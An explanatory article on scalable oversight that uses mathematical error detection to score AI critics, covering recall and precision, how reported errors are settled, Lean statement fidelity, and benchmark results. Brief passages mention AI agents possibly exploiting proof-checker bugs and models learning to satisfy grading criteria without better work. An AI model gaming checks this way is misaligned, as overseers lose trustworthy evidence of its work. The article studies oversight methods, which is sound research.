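# Mathematical error detection as a testbed for AI-assisted oversight

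## The problem of overseeing AI work, and why mathematics is used to study it

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that studies how to supervise AI systems whose work the supervisor cannot fully check. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, define it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people "on most skills relevant to the task at hand". In one common approach, a second AI system, called a critic, does part of the checking by reading the work and reporting the faults it finds. Someone then has to decide how much to trust its reports. Researchers study that decision in mathematics because mathematicians can often establish, eventually, whether a reported error is real, which makes it possible to count how often a critic is right.

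### An overseer, a long report and a critic

Suppose an AI agent runs several hundred experiments over a weekend and writes a sixty-page report recommending a change to how an AI company trains its next model. To check the report properly, a research manager at the company would have to read the code, rerun many of the experiments and follow an argument that relies on papers she does not know, but she has only an afternoon. She is what researchers call the overseer, the person who must decide whether to accept the work. A weaker but trusted AI system can also fill this role.

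She gives the report to a second model and asks what is wrong with it. This critic returns three flags, each reporting one problem. According to the critic, a comparison on page 12 uses two different test sets, a statistical test on page 31 treats runs as independent although they share a random seed, and the conclusion is stronger than the data support. She can probably confirm the flag about the test sets by opening two files. The flag about the conclusion is harder to check, because a manager who could judge it unaided would have had little need for the critic. If the critic had returned no flags, she would not know whether the report was sound or the critic had missed something.

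An AI critic's fluent explanation of a fault is weak evidence that the fault exists, because a language model can also write one for a fault that does not. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. The paper traces most of the AI reviewers' incorrect criticisms to a limited grasp of a subfield's conventions, a tendency to lose track of long papers, and a habit of inflating minor issues. A critic reading a sixty-page report could easily have all three weaknesses. Asking more critics helps less than one would hope, because reviewers built on similar models tend to miss the same errors. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a case in which a panel of nine model judges was equivalent to about two independent votes.

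The manager has no record of how often this critic's flags have been right or how many errors it has missed. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* argues that a measured record is a firmer basis for trust than a reputation, because people rarely check a reputation against anything.

Her situation is becoming common. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its AI model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, though it runs no part of the measured work fully autonomously, according to *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (Reuters, 2026). On Anthropic's scale, "leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level request while a human supervises, corrects the course and approves the result. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) points out that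 a person can supervise, correct and approve work without understanding it. The 26% estimate also relies on AI judgment, so readers have to decide how far to trust it. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, Claude investigated how the work was done, and a separate Claude model assigned the level of automation, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026).

An overseer may be unable to check work because it is too difficult for her, the case the 2022 definition addresses, or because there is too much of it. Bodkin and colleagues expect volume to overwhelm human oversight long before AI output becomes too difficult for experts to understand. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*. They found that even non-technical employees would need half the working week to read everything their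 Claude agents produce.

### A short history of the idea

The problem got its present name, scalable oversight, in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, which gives the example of a robot that cleans offices. Its designers would like to reward it according to how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours. Such inspections take too long to repeat for every round of training, so the designers use signals that are quicker to check, such as visible dirt. But a robot trained on visible dirt alone can be rewarded for hiding the mess under the rug. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Amodei proposed debate, in which two models argue for opposing answers before a judge, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises it. In 2022 William Saunders and colleagues introduced models that write critiques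 of AI output to help human evaluators, though Recchia, Mangat and colleagues observe in *FindTheFlaws* (2026) that this early critique research used relatively simple tasks, such as topic-based summaries. Hunter Lightman and colleagues used mathematics in 2023 to show that supervising the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning can work better than supervising only its final answers, according to Overman and Bayati in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026). In 2024 researchers at OpenAI trained critics to find bugs in computer code. As of 2026, Bodkin and colleagues knew of no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production.

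### What it takes to score a critic

To test an oversight method, experimenters need work that is too hard for the overseer but for which they know the right answer. Bowman and colleagues chose tasks on which human specialists succeed but unaided non-specialists and the AI models of the day fail. When participants could chat with an unreliable AI assistant, they did better than the assistant alone and better than they did without it.

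Ground truth is the settled answer against which an experimenter scores a critic. It can come from a verifier, which is a procedure that settles whether work is correct, such as a computer program that checks every step of a formal proof or a complete set of tests for a piece of software. It can also come from other sources, such as an author who admits a mistake. A domain without a verifier is a kind of work for which no such procedure exists, such as judging the manager's proposed change to training before anyone has tried it.

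A small invented example illustrates the remaining terms. A critic reads 100 proofs, of which 20 contain exactly one error each and 80 are correct, and raises at most one flag per proof. We assume for now that every flag on a flawed proof points at the actual error.

| | Flag | No flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed proofs | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Correct proofs | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

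The base rate is the share of works that contain an error before anyone checks (here 20 of 100, or 20%). Recall is the share of real errors that the critic finds (16 of 20, or 80%). The false alarm rate is the share of correct works that the critic flags (8 of 80, or 10%). Precision is the share of the critic's flags that are real errors (16 of 24, or about 67%).

In practice, an overseer sees only the bottom row of this table, which shows that the critic flagged 24 proofs and passed 76. She would need ground truth to learn which flags are correct and that four of the passed proofs contain an error. When she receives a flag, she would like to know the critic's precision, the share of its flags that are correct. In this example it is two-thirds. But precision depends on the mix of proofs as well as on the critic. If fewer of the proofs were flawed, precision would fall even if the critic's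 recall and false alarm rate stayed the same.

Recall alone can make a poor critic look good, since a model that objects to every step of every proof will catch all the errors. An experimenter needs correct work as well as flawed work to expose such a critic, which is why Recchia and colleagues collected both. They also point out that most earlier studies of oversight focused on whether a judge reached the right verdict on a solution, and paid far less attention to whether the judge had found the actual fault. If, contrary to the assumption above, four of the 16 flags on flawed proofs object to a correct step, the verdict "flawed" is still right all 16 times, but recall drops to 12 of 20 and precision to 12 of 24. An overseer who relies on the critic's explanation to repair the proof or decide whether the fault matters needs these lower figures.

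### Why mathematics lends itself to this

It is often much easier to check an alleged error than to check the whole work. A reader who cannot confirm that a 50-page proof is valid may still be able to decide whether one particular step follows from the step before. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for comparing AI models that relies on this asymmetry.

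For example, those 50 pages might contain a lemma stating that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n ≥ 0. This is true for n from 0 to 39, and a tired reader might let it pass. A critic flags the lemma and gives the counterexample n = 40, which produces 1681, or 41 × 41. The overseer can confirm the error with one multiplication, without understanding the rest of the proof.

Marro and colleagues define a witness as an object that certifies an error and can be checked against a short excerpt of the work. A checker with a limited budget of effort upholds each witness, rejects it or leaves it unresolved. The checker must be sound, meaning that it never upholds a bad witness, so an upheld witness proves that the answer is wrong. If no critic produces a witness, that shows only that the answer survived these critics at this level of effort. Marro and colleagues acknowledge that some kinds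 of work lack this structure, including subjective evaluation and claims that something exists made without constructing an example. Such an existence claim may contain no short passage that a counterexample could contradict.

Mathematics differs from other fields in degree. *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (2026) calls domains with open-ended questions, such as philosophy and poetry, "semi-verifiable". These domains have standards of good and bad work, but the standards are difficult to turn into a consistent signal, and a model trained against a written list of criteria can learn to satisfy the list without doing better work.

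Mathematics does not supply complete ground truth either. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a family of open language models, introduces MathErrataBench, a test in which models look for issues in 200 mathematics preprints. The 717 known issues come mostly from corrections that authors made to their own papers in later versions. Scorers can measure the share of these issues that a model finds, but they leave additional flags unpenalised because each could be a false alarm or a real error that no author has noticed. In terms of the table above, the test therefore yields an estimate of recall, but not of precision or the false alarm rate. The *K2-Horizon* report also notes that most mathematics written by language models comes with no way to check it, and that even a formal check will miss prose that overstates what the theorems show.

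### The argument from mathematics to other work

This work would interest few people besides mathematicians if it were only about refereeing mathematics papers. A further argument connects it to the manager with her sixty pages.

1. In mathematics, someone eventually settles whether a reported error is real, so researchers can score a critic's flags.
2. The scores measure a general skill at finding faults in reasoning, of which skill at mathematics is one instance.
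3. A critic that has this skill keeps it on work whose faults nobody will ever settle.
4. So a good score in mathematics justifies an overseer in trusting the critic on such work.

Many reports of errors in mathematics get settled because authors publish a correction, someone finds a counterexample, or a proof checker accepts or rejects a formal proof. Some reports stay unresolved for years, and the settled ones may not be representative of the rest.

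The claim that the scores measure something general is also empirical, and it can be tested because other fields have ground truth too. Recchia and colleagues gave the same models flawed and correct solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, coding, law and the constructed language Lojban, and scored them against experts' annotations. If the same critics do well on theorems, contract law and surgery, that supports the claim. But a critic could be excellent at algebra and mediocre at everything else, in which case its mathematical record would be of little use to the manager.

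No experiment can directly test the claim that error-detection skill carries over to work where no one can establish the right answer. Scoring a critic on a research plan requires ground truth about the plan, and a plan with known ground truth is no longer that kind of work. Researchers can come close, for example by hiding known answers from everyone involved or by using questions that took many years to resolve, but they still have to extrapolate from these cases. This extrapolation is also the most disputed step, partly because training has advanced fastest in domains where answers can be checked.

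The conclusion raises the question of what a critic's record must be good enough to justify, which measurement cannot answer. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* proposes to compare review by AI agents with actual human review, including its errors. By that standard, a critic with a known and decent record might be good enough to use quite soon. Bodkin and colleagues hold that AI review cannot replace human understanding of AI systems unless someone proves that such review is adequate. In their view, a critic may assist the manager, but its good record in mathematics would not entitle her to approve a report she does not understand.

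## How a reported mathematical error is settled

Settling a flag means establishing whether the error it reports is real. Mathematicians usually do this in one of four ways: they find a counterexample, the author issues a correction, experts rule on the point, or someone writes a formal proof in the programming language Lean. A counterexample shows that a statement is false, while a Lean proof can show that a theorem is true without settling whether any written argument for it works.

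### Counterexamples

The earlier lemma was that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n ≥ 0. A critic refutes it with n = 40, which gives 1681, or 41². The overseer can check this without trusting the critic or knowing how it found the number.

She still does not know how serious the error is. If the main theorem uses the lemma only for n below 40, the author can restrict the lemma to those values and keep the theorem, even though the critic was right about the error.

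In July 2026 a counterexample of this kind settled a famous question. According to the Jacobian conjecture, a function built from polynomials that maps a space to itself is reversible whenever a quantity called its Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a function in three dimensions whose determinant is always −2 but which sends several points to the same place, so it cannot be reversed. According to Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'*, the function fitted into one social media post and other mathematicians found it easy to verify. Fortune (2026) reported that they had done so by the next morning in London. The counterexample does not settle the two-dimensional case, which is still open.

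Other counterexamples take much more work to check. If a conjecture is about groups with two particular properties, someone disputing it has to construct groups and prove that they have both. That proof may be as long as any other, and as likely to contain errors.

A counterexample can also refute the wrong statement. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes an objection to a lemma about a probability of failure, which the manuscript marked with a bar over a symbol. Software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped the bar, so the formula appeared to be about the probability of success. The objection was plausible for the altered formula and could have supported a counterexample to it. The auditors withdrew the objection after checking the typeset source. An AI critic that reads extracted text could make the same mistake,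 and an overseer who checked only its arithmetic would agree with the critic.

No counterexample can expose a gap in the proof of a true theorem. Suppose a lemma claims that n² + n + 41 is prime for n from 0 to 39, which is true, and the author's entire proof is that she tried the values up to 10 and found no exception. A critic who flags this proof is right, since eleven cases do not establish forty, but it cannot produce a value of n for which the lemma fails. It can point out that the same reasoning would also "prove" the false claim that n² + n + 41 is prime for every n. The author may answer that she had a further reason, which any specialist would supply. Calculation cannot settle whether the proof as written is good enough, so someone has to judge.

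### Corrections by authors and rulings by experts

The author can often judge a flag with the least effort, because she knows what she meant and where the argument is fragile. Authors sometimes act within hours. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes one such case. But an author may take years to answer, or never answer, and her silence is not evidence that the flag was wrong.

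A correction shows that the author thought something needed changing, but it may not reveal what prompted the change. To credit a critic, a scorer therefore has to compare the two versions and decide whether the author repaired the fault the critic flagged or a different one nearby. Authors also have a reason to describe a serious error as a misprint. And an author may rewrite a sound paragraph because that is easier than arguing with a mistaken critic, which would make a false alarm look like a real error that the critic found.

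When the author disagrees or does not answer, other specialists can rule on the flag. They read the disputed passage and judge whether a competent reader could get from one line to the next. This method suits gaps, but it takes time from the few people who know the subject, and the result depends on how much they checked. Sienicki and Sienicki sort such results into four kinds. A confirmed error requires a false statement, an invalid inference, a violated hypothesis or a reproducible counterexample. An unresolved gap is a necessary step without sufficient justification. An expository omission is a missing derivation that a reader can recover without changing the claim. The fourth kind, "verification incomplete", applies when nobody checked deeply enough to say.

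The last label matters for scoring. Sienicki and Sienicki looked at 18 assessments of ten mathematical results that OpenAI announced in August 2026. Two reviewers read the eighth result, on a conjecture in convex geometry. Neither found an error, but one asked for minor revisions and the other asked for major ones because several analytic passages were too compressed to check. If a critic had flagged those passages, a scorer who had to mark it right or wrong would have to make up the answer. Expert opinion can also change. Sienicki and Sienicki cite an earlier OpenAI proof attempt that people first considered likely to be correct and then reassessed after specialists criticised it.

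### What Lean checks

A mathematician who uses Lean writes definitions, a statement and a proof in a language that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows, by fixed logical rules, from the axioms or from results it has already accepted. Most projects build on Mathlib, a shared library. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that it has nearly 300,000 theorems. If the kernel accepts a proof, the statement as encoded is proved, however long the proof is and whoever or whatever wrote it.

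The kernel is software and can have bugs. Breitner (2026) recounts in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding them in 2026. Users therefore export important proofs and run them through several independently written checkers, since two programs are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner also built a checker, con-leche, that comes with a formal proof of its own reliability. Breitner has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a kernel bug instead of proving what it was asked to prove, except when someone told it to. Some people had feared that agents would do this on their own.

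Formal proofs now take far less labour to produce. Hales, who led the formalisation of the Kepler conjecture on the densest way to stack spheres, estimates that its 500,000 or so lines took about 20 work-years. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had generated in 11 days. Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to verify her own results. Large proofs are still awkward to check. When Anthropic asked a Lean expert to examine the Fermat proof, his computer ran out of memory, and he could compile the code only after the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He describes this in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post about how to interpret claims of formal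 proof.

The same post gives an example of a wrongly encoded statement. Fermat's Last Theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. A careless author might write this in Lean for all "natural numbers" a, b and c. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the encoded statement is false. Lean will still compile it, because compiling a statement doesn't require a proof of it. Mathematicians would soon discover the mistake, since nobody could prove the statement.

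A mistake that makes the statement easier to prove is more dangerous. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives an example, simplified here. Let m be the least natural number n for which x + y = n has no solution in natural numbers x and y, let r = 1/(m + 1), and prove that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but m does not exist, because x = n, y = 0 is always a solution. Lean's function for finding the least element of a set returns 0 when the set is empty. A translation that uses this function therefore sets m = 0 and r = 1, and Lean accepts a theorem about a number that the original text did not define.

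Statement fidelity is whether the statement checked in Lean means what the mathematicians intended. The kernel cannot check this because it receives only the encoded statement. A reader has to compare that statement with the intended meaning, which is in a paper or in the conventions of a field. Sometimes the mismatch is obvious. Of the 290 results in OpenAI's October 2026 release that came with Lean code, around 38 had code that did not even state the paper's main theorem, according to Xena. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is the paper's Corollary 5.4.

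Even a faithful formal statement does not settle every flag. Bastounis and colleagues took the polynomial p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1, which is never negative for x ≥ −1. They wrote a proof of this fact that wrongly factors p as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked ChatGPT to turn their argument into Lean. ChatGPT found the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid Lean proof. A critic who had flagged the written proof would have been right, but a scorer who took Lean's acceptance as ground truth would have recorded a false alarm. To settle that flag formally, someone has to encode the disputed step itself and prove or refute it. Here, x = 0 refutes the step, because the false factorisation gives −1 while p(0) = 1.

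### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's model Claude and written as 17 million lines of Lean. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and governs how the prime numbers are distributed, is that every zero of the Riemann zeta function apart from the negative even integers has real part 1/2. No group of people could read 17 million lines, but the proof could be checked without anyone reading them all. The next day, the people who maintain Lean and its library certified both the statement and the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026).

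They worked through four questions that the Xena blog had set out eight days before the release. The first was whether the statement was right. Experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. The second was whether the code compiled. Dozens of people reported that it did, and that they had obtained the same exported proof file. The third was whether the code proved that statement and not a similar one. Volunteers isolated the statement in a separate file that depends only on Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. The fourth was whether the proof was valid. Lean's kernel accepted it, as did con-leche and several checkers that other people had written in different programming languages.

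On the day of the release, Andrew Sutherland of MIT published a log of his checks in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026). He reports that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the proof does not assume its conclusion as an extra axiom. One independent checker went through the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

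This is close to the best ground truth available. It was quick partly because the statement is short and uses definitions that many people had already read. If a critic had flagged the theorem as false on 20 November, anyone could have marked that flag as wrong a day later. The certification does not cover explanations of the proof in ordinary mathematical prose. Other mathematicians have yet to write these, and critics may well find fault with them.

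### Connes's rigidity conjecture

The first dispute over fidelity concerns one of the ten results that OpenAI announced on 1 August 2026. Mathematicians can build an object called a von Neumann algebra from any group, which is a collection of symmetries that can be combined and undone. Different groups sometimes give the same algebra. Alain Connes conjectured around 1980 that this never happens for groups with two properties. The first, ICC, requires every element except the identity to have infinitely many conjugates, which are the results of undoing some symmetry in the group, applying the element, and then reapplying that symmetry. The second, Kazhdan's property (T), restricts how the group can act on infinite-dimensional spaces. OpenAI's model refuted the conjecture by constructing infinitely many different groups with both properties and the same algebra (MathWorld, *Connes's Rigidity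 Conjecture*). The accompanying Lean code was 37,000 lines long.

J. L. Nielsen of the University of Kansas replied a day later that the disproof was invalid. *数学家24小时驳回OpenAI攻破的猜想！“AI证对了每句话，但已跟原猜想无关”* (梦晨, 2026) gives a detailed account of his paper. Nielsen argued that one of OpenAI's groups is not ICC and does not have property (T). He offered three possible explanations, none involving a kernel error: the code's definition of property (T) might differ from Kazhdan's, the proof might cover only part of the group, or the group in the code might not be the one in OpenAI's written description.

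His argument about ICC depends on central elements, which commute with everything in the group. A central element's only conjugate is itself, so a group with a central element other than the identity cannot be ICC. According to 梦晨, Nielsen found that OpenAI's lemmas deal with a transformed version of the construction and do not directly cover these elements. He granted that whether the lemmas cover every element of the final group depends on how two parts of the construction fit together.

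Nielsen also formalised his objections in Lean, and they compiled. Unless Lean's logic is inconsistent, it cannot accept both a proof that a group has property (T) and a proof that the same group, under the same definition, lacks it. So the two files must differ in the group or in the definitions, and finding where requires reading them side by side.

Nielsen's abstract, which theHigherGeometer (2026) was still sharing on Mastodon in mid-September, ends with the words "The conjecture remains open," but later work shows that the conjecture is false. *ICC property (T) groups without W\*-superrigidity* (Zhou, 2026) constructs a different pair of groups that also refutes it. Shuoxing Zhou worked independently of OpenAI, with help from one of its public models, and had a preliminary manuscript by 27 July. *Two non-isomorphic ICC property (T) groups with isomorphic group von Neumann algebras*,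 which Anthropic hosts, gives another pair.

A counterexample built from new groups cannot answer the objection that OpenAI's group lacks property (T). The evidence on that objection also favours OpenAI, but it is thinner. Zhou explains how OpenAI's construction works and describes its groups as ICC with property (T). The one specialist assessment in the Sienickis' audit found the construction sound, but the Sienickis note that nobody has independently reproduced OpenAI's stronger claim of an infinite family. For someone scoring Nielsen as a critic, the claim that the conjecture remains open is wrong, and the claim that OpenAI's group lacks property (T) is probably wrong.

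### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Whether a smooth flow can develop a singularity, a point where the solution breaks down, is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that a singularity can form when a suitable force acts on the fluid. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, the result establishes statements C and D of the official problem, and OpenAI's model took another 17 hours to formalise and verify the proof in Lean.

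In October Bastounis and colleagues compared the written paper with the Lean code and found that they contain different arguments. One lemma concerns a function F on a two-dimensional torus and the operation N⁻¹, which undoes differentiation in a fixed direction. The paper bounds the first m derivatives of N⁻¹F by the first m + 4 derivatives of F. The corresponding Lean results are weaker because they need m + 5. The paper's lemma is still correct, as a short calculation shows. F can be written as a sum of waves with frequencies k. Taking m derivatives multiplies each wave by at most about |k|ᵐ, and applying N⁻¹ multiplies it by at most about another |k|. A bound on the first m + 4 derivatives of F limits the size of each wave to about |k|⁻⁽ᵐ⁺⁴⁾. The product is |k|⁻³, and in two dimensions these terms have a finite sum. The Lean proof uses a looser estimate that requires |k|⁻⁴, and therefore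 one more derivative.

A second mismatch is harder to assess. The paper bounds an integral involving the pressure by one quantity. The Lean proof takes a different route, so its bound also contains a quantity that measures how steeply the velocity varies, and neither bound simply replaces the other.

Bastounis and colleagues object to treating the Lean code as a certificate for the paper. They accept that the code proves the theorem, and they do not claim that the written proof is wrong. OpenAI describes its repository as containing formalisations "of the results presented in" the paper. That description is fair if "results" means the main theorems, but misleading if readers take it to include every lemma and argument. So the theorem stands, but the written proof needs the same refereeing as any other. If a critic flags a lemma in the written proof, the Lean file can be used to score the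 critic only if it contains that lemma.

### Could formal proof replace critics?

If Lean can check 17 million lines in an afternoon, fallible critics may seem unnecessary. AI systems could supply a formal proof with every theorem, and people could read only the statement, which is usually far shorter. There is plenty of enthusiasm for formalising mathematics on this scale. Hales reports that a project launched in September 2026 aims to translate all known mathematics into formal code.

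The Riemann hypothesis is the best case for the proposal, because a few experts read a short statement, machines did the rest, and a critic could have added little to the verdict. Formal proof is also a better check than a critic in one respect, because the overseer knows that the encoded theorem is true once the kernel accepts a proof, but learns little when a critic finds nothing.

But the statement is not always short. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks from which all finite groups are made, and the company Axiom announced a formal proof of it in 2026. Reading the statement requires about 5,600 lines of definitions, in a library that an AI wrote. According to the Xena post, its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest definitions carefully. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code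 proves it. This is reasonable, since most wrong versions of such an intricate list would be false and therefore unprovable, but it is not the same as people checking the statement. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem, relies on over 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib.

Disputes are also not always about the headline statement. In the Connes case, the dispute was about the underlying definitions. In the Navier–Stokes case, nobody disputed the theorem, but a mathematician who wants to reuse one of the paper's lemmas needs that lemma to be true as written. A release can also include claims that its code doesn't prove. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) describes six manuscripts from December 2026 on spaces that resemble a four-dimensional sphere but differ from it in their smooth structure.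 Lean accepted a proof that one such space exists, which is enough to refute the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions. The manuscripts also claim that there are infinitely many.

Meta tried something close to having AI critics take over the comparison of statements as well. In spring 2026 it announced Lean translations of 26 mathematics textbooks, and it relied mainly on other AI systems to check that the translations were faithful. Bastounis and colleagues quote a Lean user, Jack McCarthy, who examined one book for which Meta claimed to have formalised 56% of the target statements. He could not find a single accurate formalisation. In October, Hales still listed the project among the year's milestones.

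Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can decide, for every mathematical text, whether its definitions make sense and so whether a faithful translation exists. I doubt the theorem matters much for settling a reported error.

It covers texts contrived around equations that no method can solve, where a person would be as stuck as a machine. It does not prevent anyone from checking an ordinary definition in an ordinary paper.

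The better lesson from their work is how they checked the Navier–Stokes paper. They put their suspicions to OpenAI's own model, which located each of the two mismatches in a little over three minutes, and then worked through the mathematics by hand. The model acted as a critic, checking whether the paper matched its code, which the kernel does not do. Formal proof can find invalid steps in the encoded argument, but a critic still has to check the definitions, the prose and how much the paper claims. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) include several of the people most committed to formalisation. Their *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* supports a large coordinated effort but warns that a hasty one would probably do lasting damage.

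### Which errors get settled

Every method in this section starts with somebody noticing a possible error, so the errors on record are not a random sample of all errors. Famous results get more attention. Dozens of people compiled the Riemann proof within a day, while an ordinary preprint may never have a reader who works through its third lemma. Once noticed, a false formula with a counterexample is settled quickly, but a doubtful gap may stay in dispute until everyone loses interest.

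This can make a critic's recall look much higher than it is. Suppose a set of papers contains 100 errors, 50 of them false formulas and 50 gaps. A critic finds 45 of the false formulas and 15 of the gaps, so its recall is 60%. Suppose also that people eventually settle 40 of the false formulas but only 10 of the gaps, and that the critic's recall on each kind is the same for settled errors as for all errors. The record will then contain 50 errors, of which the critic found 39 (36 false formulas and 3 gaps), so its recorded recall will be 78%.

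Most of the known issues in MathErrataBench come from corrections that authors made before any critic read their papers. These corrections still favour errors that somebody could notice, but they arise independently of the critic. The bias is worse when errors become known because the critic flagged them. If nobody else reads the papers, the critic found every known error, so its recorded recall is 100% however many it missed.

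## What AI critics find in real mathematics papers

Researchers can test in two ways whether AI critics catch errors in real mathematics papers. One is to give a critic the uncorrected versions of papers that their authors later corrected and count how many of the known errors it finds. This measures recall, but only on errors that people had already noticed. The other is to give a critic papers with no known errors and examine what it flags. This can show that critics catch errors people missed, but someone must first work out whether each flag is a real error, without a known correction to compare it with.

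### Errors that authors had already corrected

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced SPOT, an early test of whether models can rediscover known errors in papers. It covers 83 papers from ten scientific fields, containing 91 errors that the papers' authors had acknowledged, 59 in published corrections and 32 in retractions. The best of ten models, OpenAI's o3, found only 21.1% of the errors, and only 6.1% of the problems it flagged matched one of them.

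o3's detection rate varied widely by kind of error. Given four attempts at each paper, it found none of the 27 duplicated or manipulated images among the 91 errors, but it found 62.6% of the 37 errors in equations and proofs. So by 2025 one critic could already find many mathematical errors, though not reliably in a single reading.

The 6.1% figure probably underestimates precision, because Son and colleagues counted every flag that matched no acknowledged error as false. To justify this rule, they cite case studies in which specialists read the models' reports and found misunderstandings typical of students, and they conclude that unlisted real errors were very unlikely. But 76 of the 83 papers had only one listed error, and a long technical paper can easily contain a second that nobody has acknowledged.

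MathErrataBench, which appeared about 18 months after SPOT, drops this rule and focuses on mathematics. A model receives the full source text of a preprint and returns a list of issues, with the location, severity and an explanation of each. Most of the 200 preprints are in numerical analysis, which studies methods for computing approximate answers. The 717 known issues exclude typos, style problems and omitted routine algebra.

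A typical issue involves a method that solves an equation in small steps of size h. According to the theorem, a certain error shrinks like h⁴, but expanding the formula gives only h³, so halving the step would cut the error by a factor of about 8, not 16. In another preprint, an algorithm uses a random process to simulate quantities that must never be negative, but the process starts at zero and is negative with probability one half at any later time.

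The table gives results for five of the eleven models tested: the best, the second-best, two that came close behind the second-best, and the weakest.

| Model | All issues (717) | Serious issues (47) | Issues in formal results (476) | Overclaims in prose (131) | Papers with every known issue found (200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 77.4% | 95.7% | 78.6% | 74.0% | 46.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.1% | 83.0% | 60.1% | 36.6% | 17.5% |
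| Claude Opus 5.5 | 53.8% | 80.9% | 61.3% | 45.0% | 24.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.5% | 89.4% | 57.1% | 42.0% | 17.0% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 21.6% | 53.2% | 27.9% | 7.6% | 6.0% |

The comparison between models is rough because GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini-3.8-Flash ran at a medium reasoning setting, while the other three in the table ran at their maximum.

GPT-6 Astra found 45 of the 47 serious issues. An issue counts as serious if it has no known repair, or if repairing it fully would require an essentially new proof or a major loss to the result. All eleven models found a larger share of the serious issues than of the others, possibly because a deep fault causes problems in more places, which gives a critic more chances to notice it. Because the sample is small, two misses in 47 are compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 1% to 14%.

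An overclaim is a statement that goes further than the work supports. In one preprint, the prose describes a faster kind of convergence when a parameter shrinks, but the analysis proves only a slower kind for each fixed value. The average model found 35% of the overclaims in prose, compared with 50% of the issues in formal results. Overclaims also matter to overseers outside mathematics, such as the manager in the opening example, who received a flag that a conclusion was stronger than the data support. To find an overclaim, a critic has to understand both what the mathematics establishes and how an ordinary reader would interpret the sentence.

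The gap is much smaller for the best model, GPT-6 Astra, which found 74.0% of the overclaims in prose and 78.6% of the issues in formal results, so stronger models may overcome this difficulty. Still, the only serious issue that all eleven models missed was a claim in prose.

### Complete reviews and extra flags

A referee would like to find everything wrong with a paper. GPT-6 Astra found every known issue in 92 of the 200 preprints, or 46%. This is lower than its 77.4% recall because the preprints have an average of 3.6 known issues each. A critic with a 77.4% chance of finding each issue, independently of the others, would find all the issues in a four-issue paper 36% of the time.

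GPT-6 Astra found every known issue in 92 preprints, but it also described each issue correctly in only 24 of them (12% of all preprints tested). A correct description had to match the benchmark's severity rating, the type of passage affected and, if the issue was in a formal result, the specific result. Human referees would probably disagree about some severities too. But an author who receives fifteen flags has to decide which to deal with first, and a critic that cannot tell a fatal flaw from a local slip gives her little help with that.

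GPT-6 Astra reported roughly fifteen issues per paper, while the other models reported between two and seven. MathErrataBench does not penalise extra flags, so a model that reports more issues has more chances to match something on the list.

At 15 flags per paper, GPT-6 Astra raised about 3,000 flags and recovered 555 known issues. If each recovered issue accounts for one flag, about 2,400 flags matched no known issue. SPOT's rule would count all of these as false, which would put the model's precision at about 18%. If most of them were real errors that the authors never noticed, the model would be an extraordinarily good critic. The benchmark results are consistent with both possibilities, and the overseer's workload depends on which is true.

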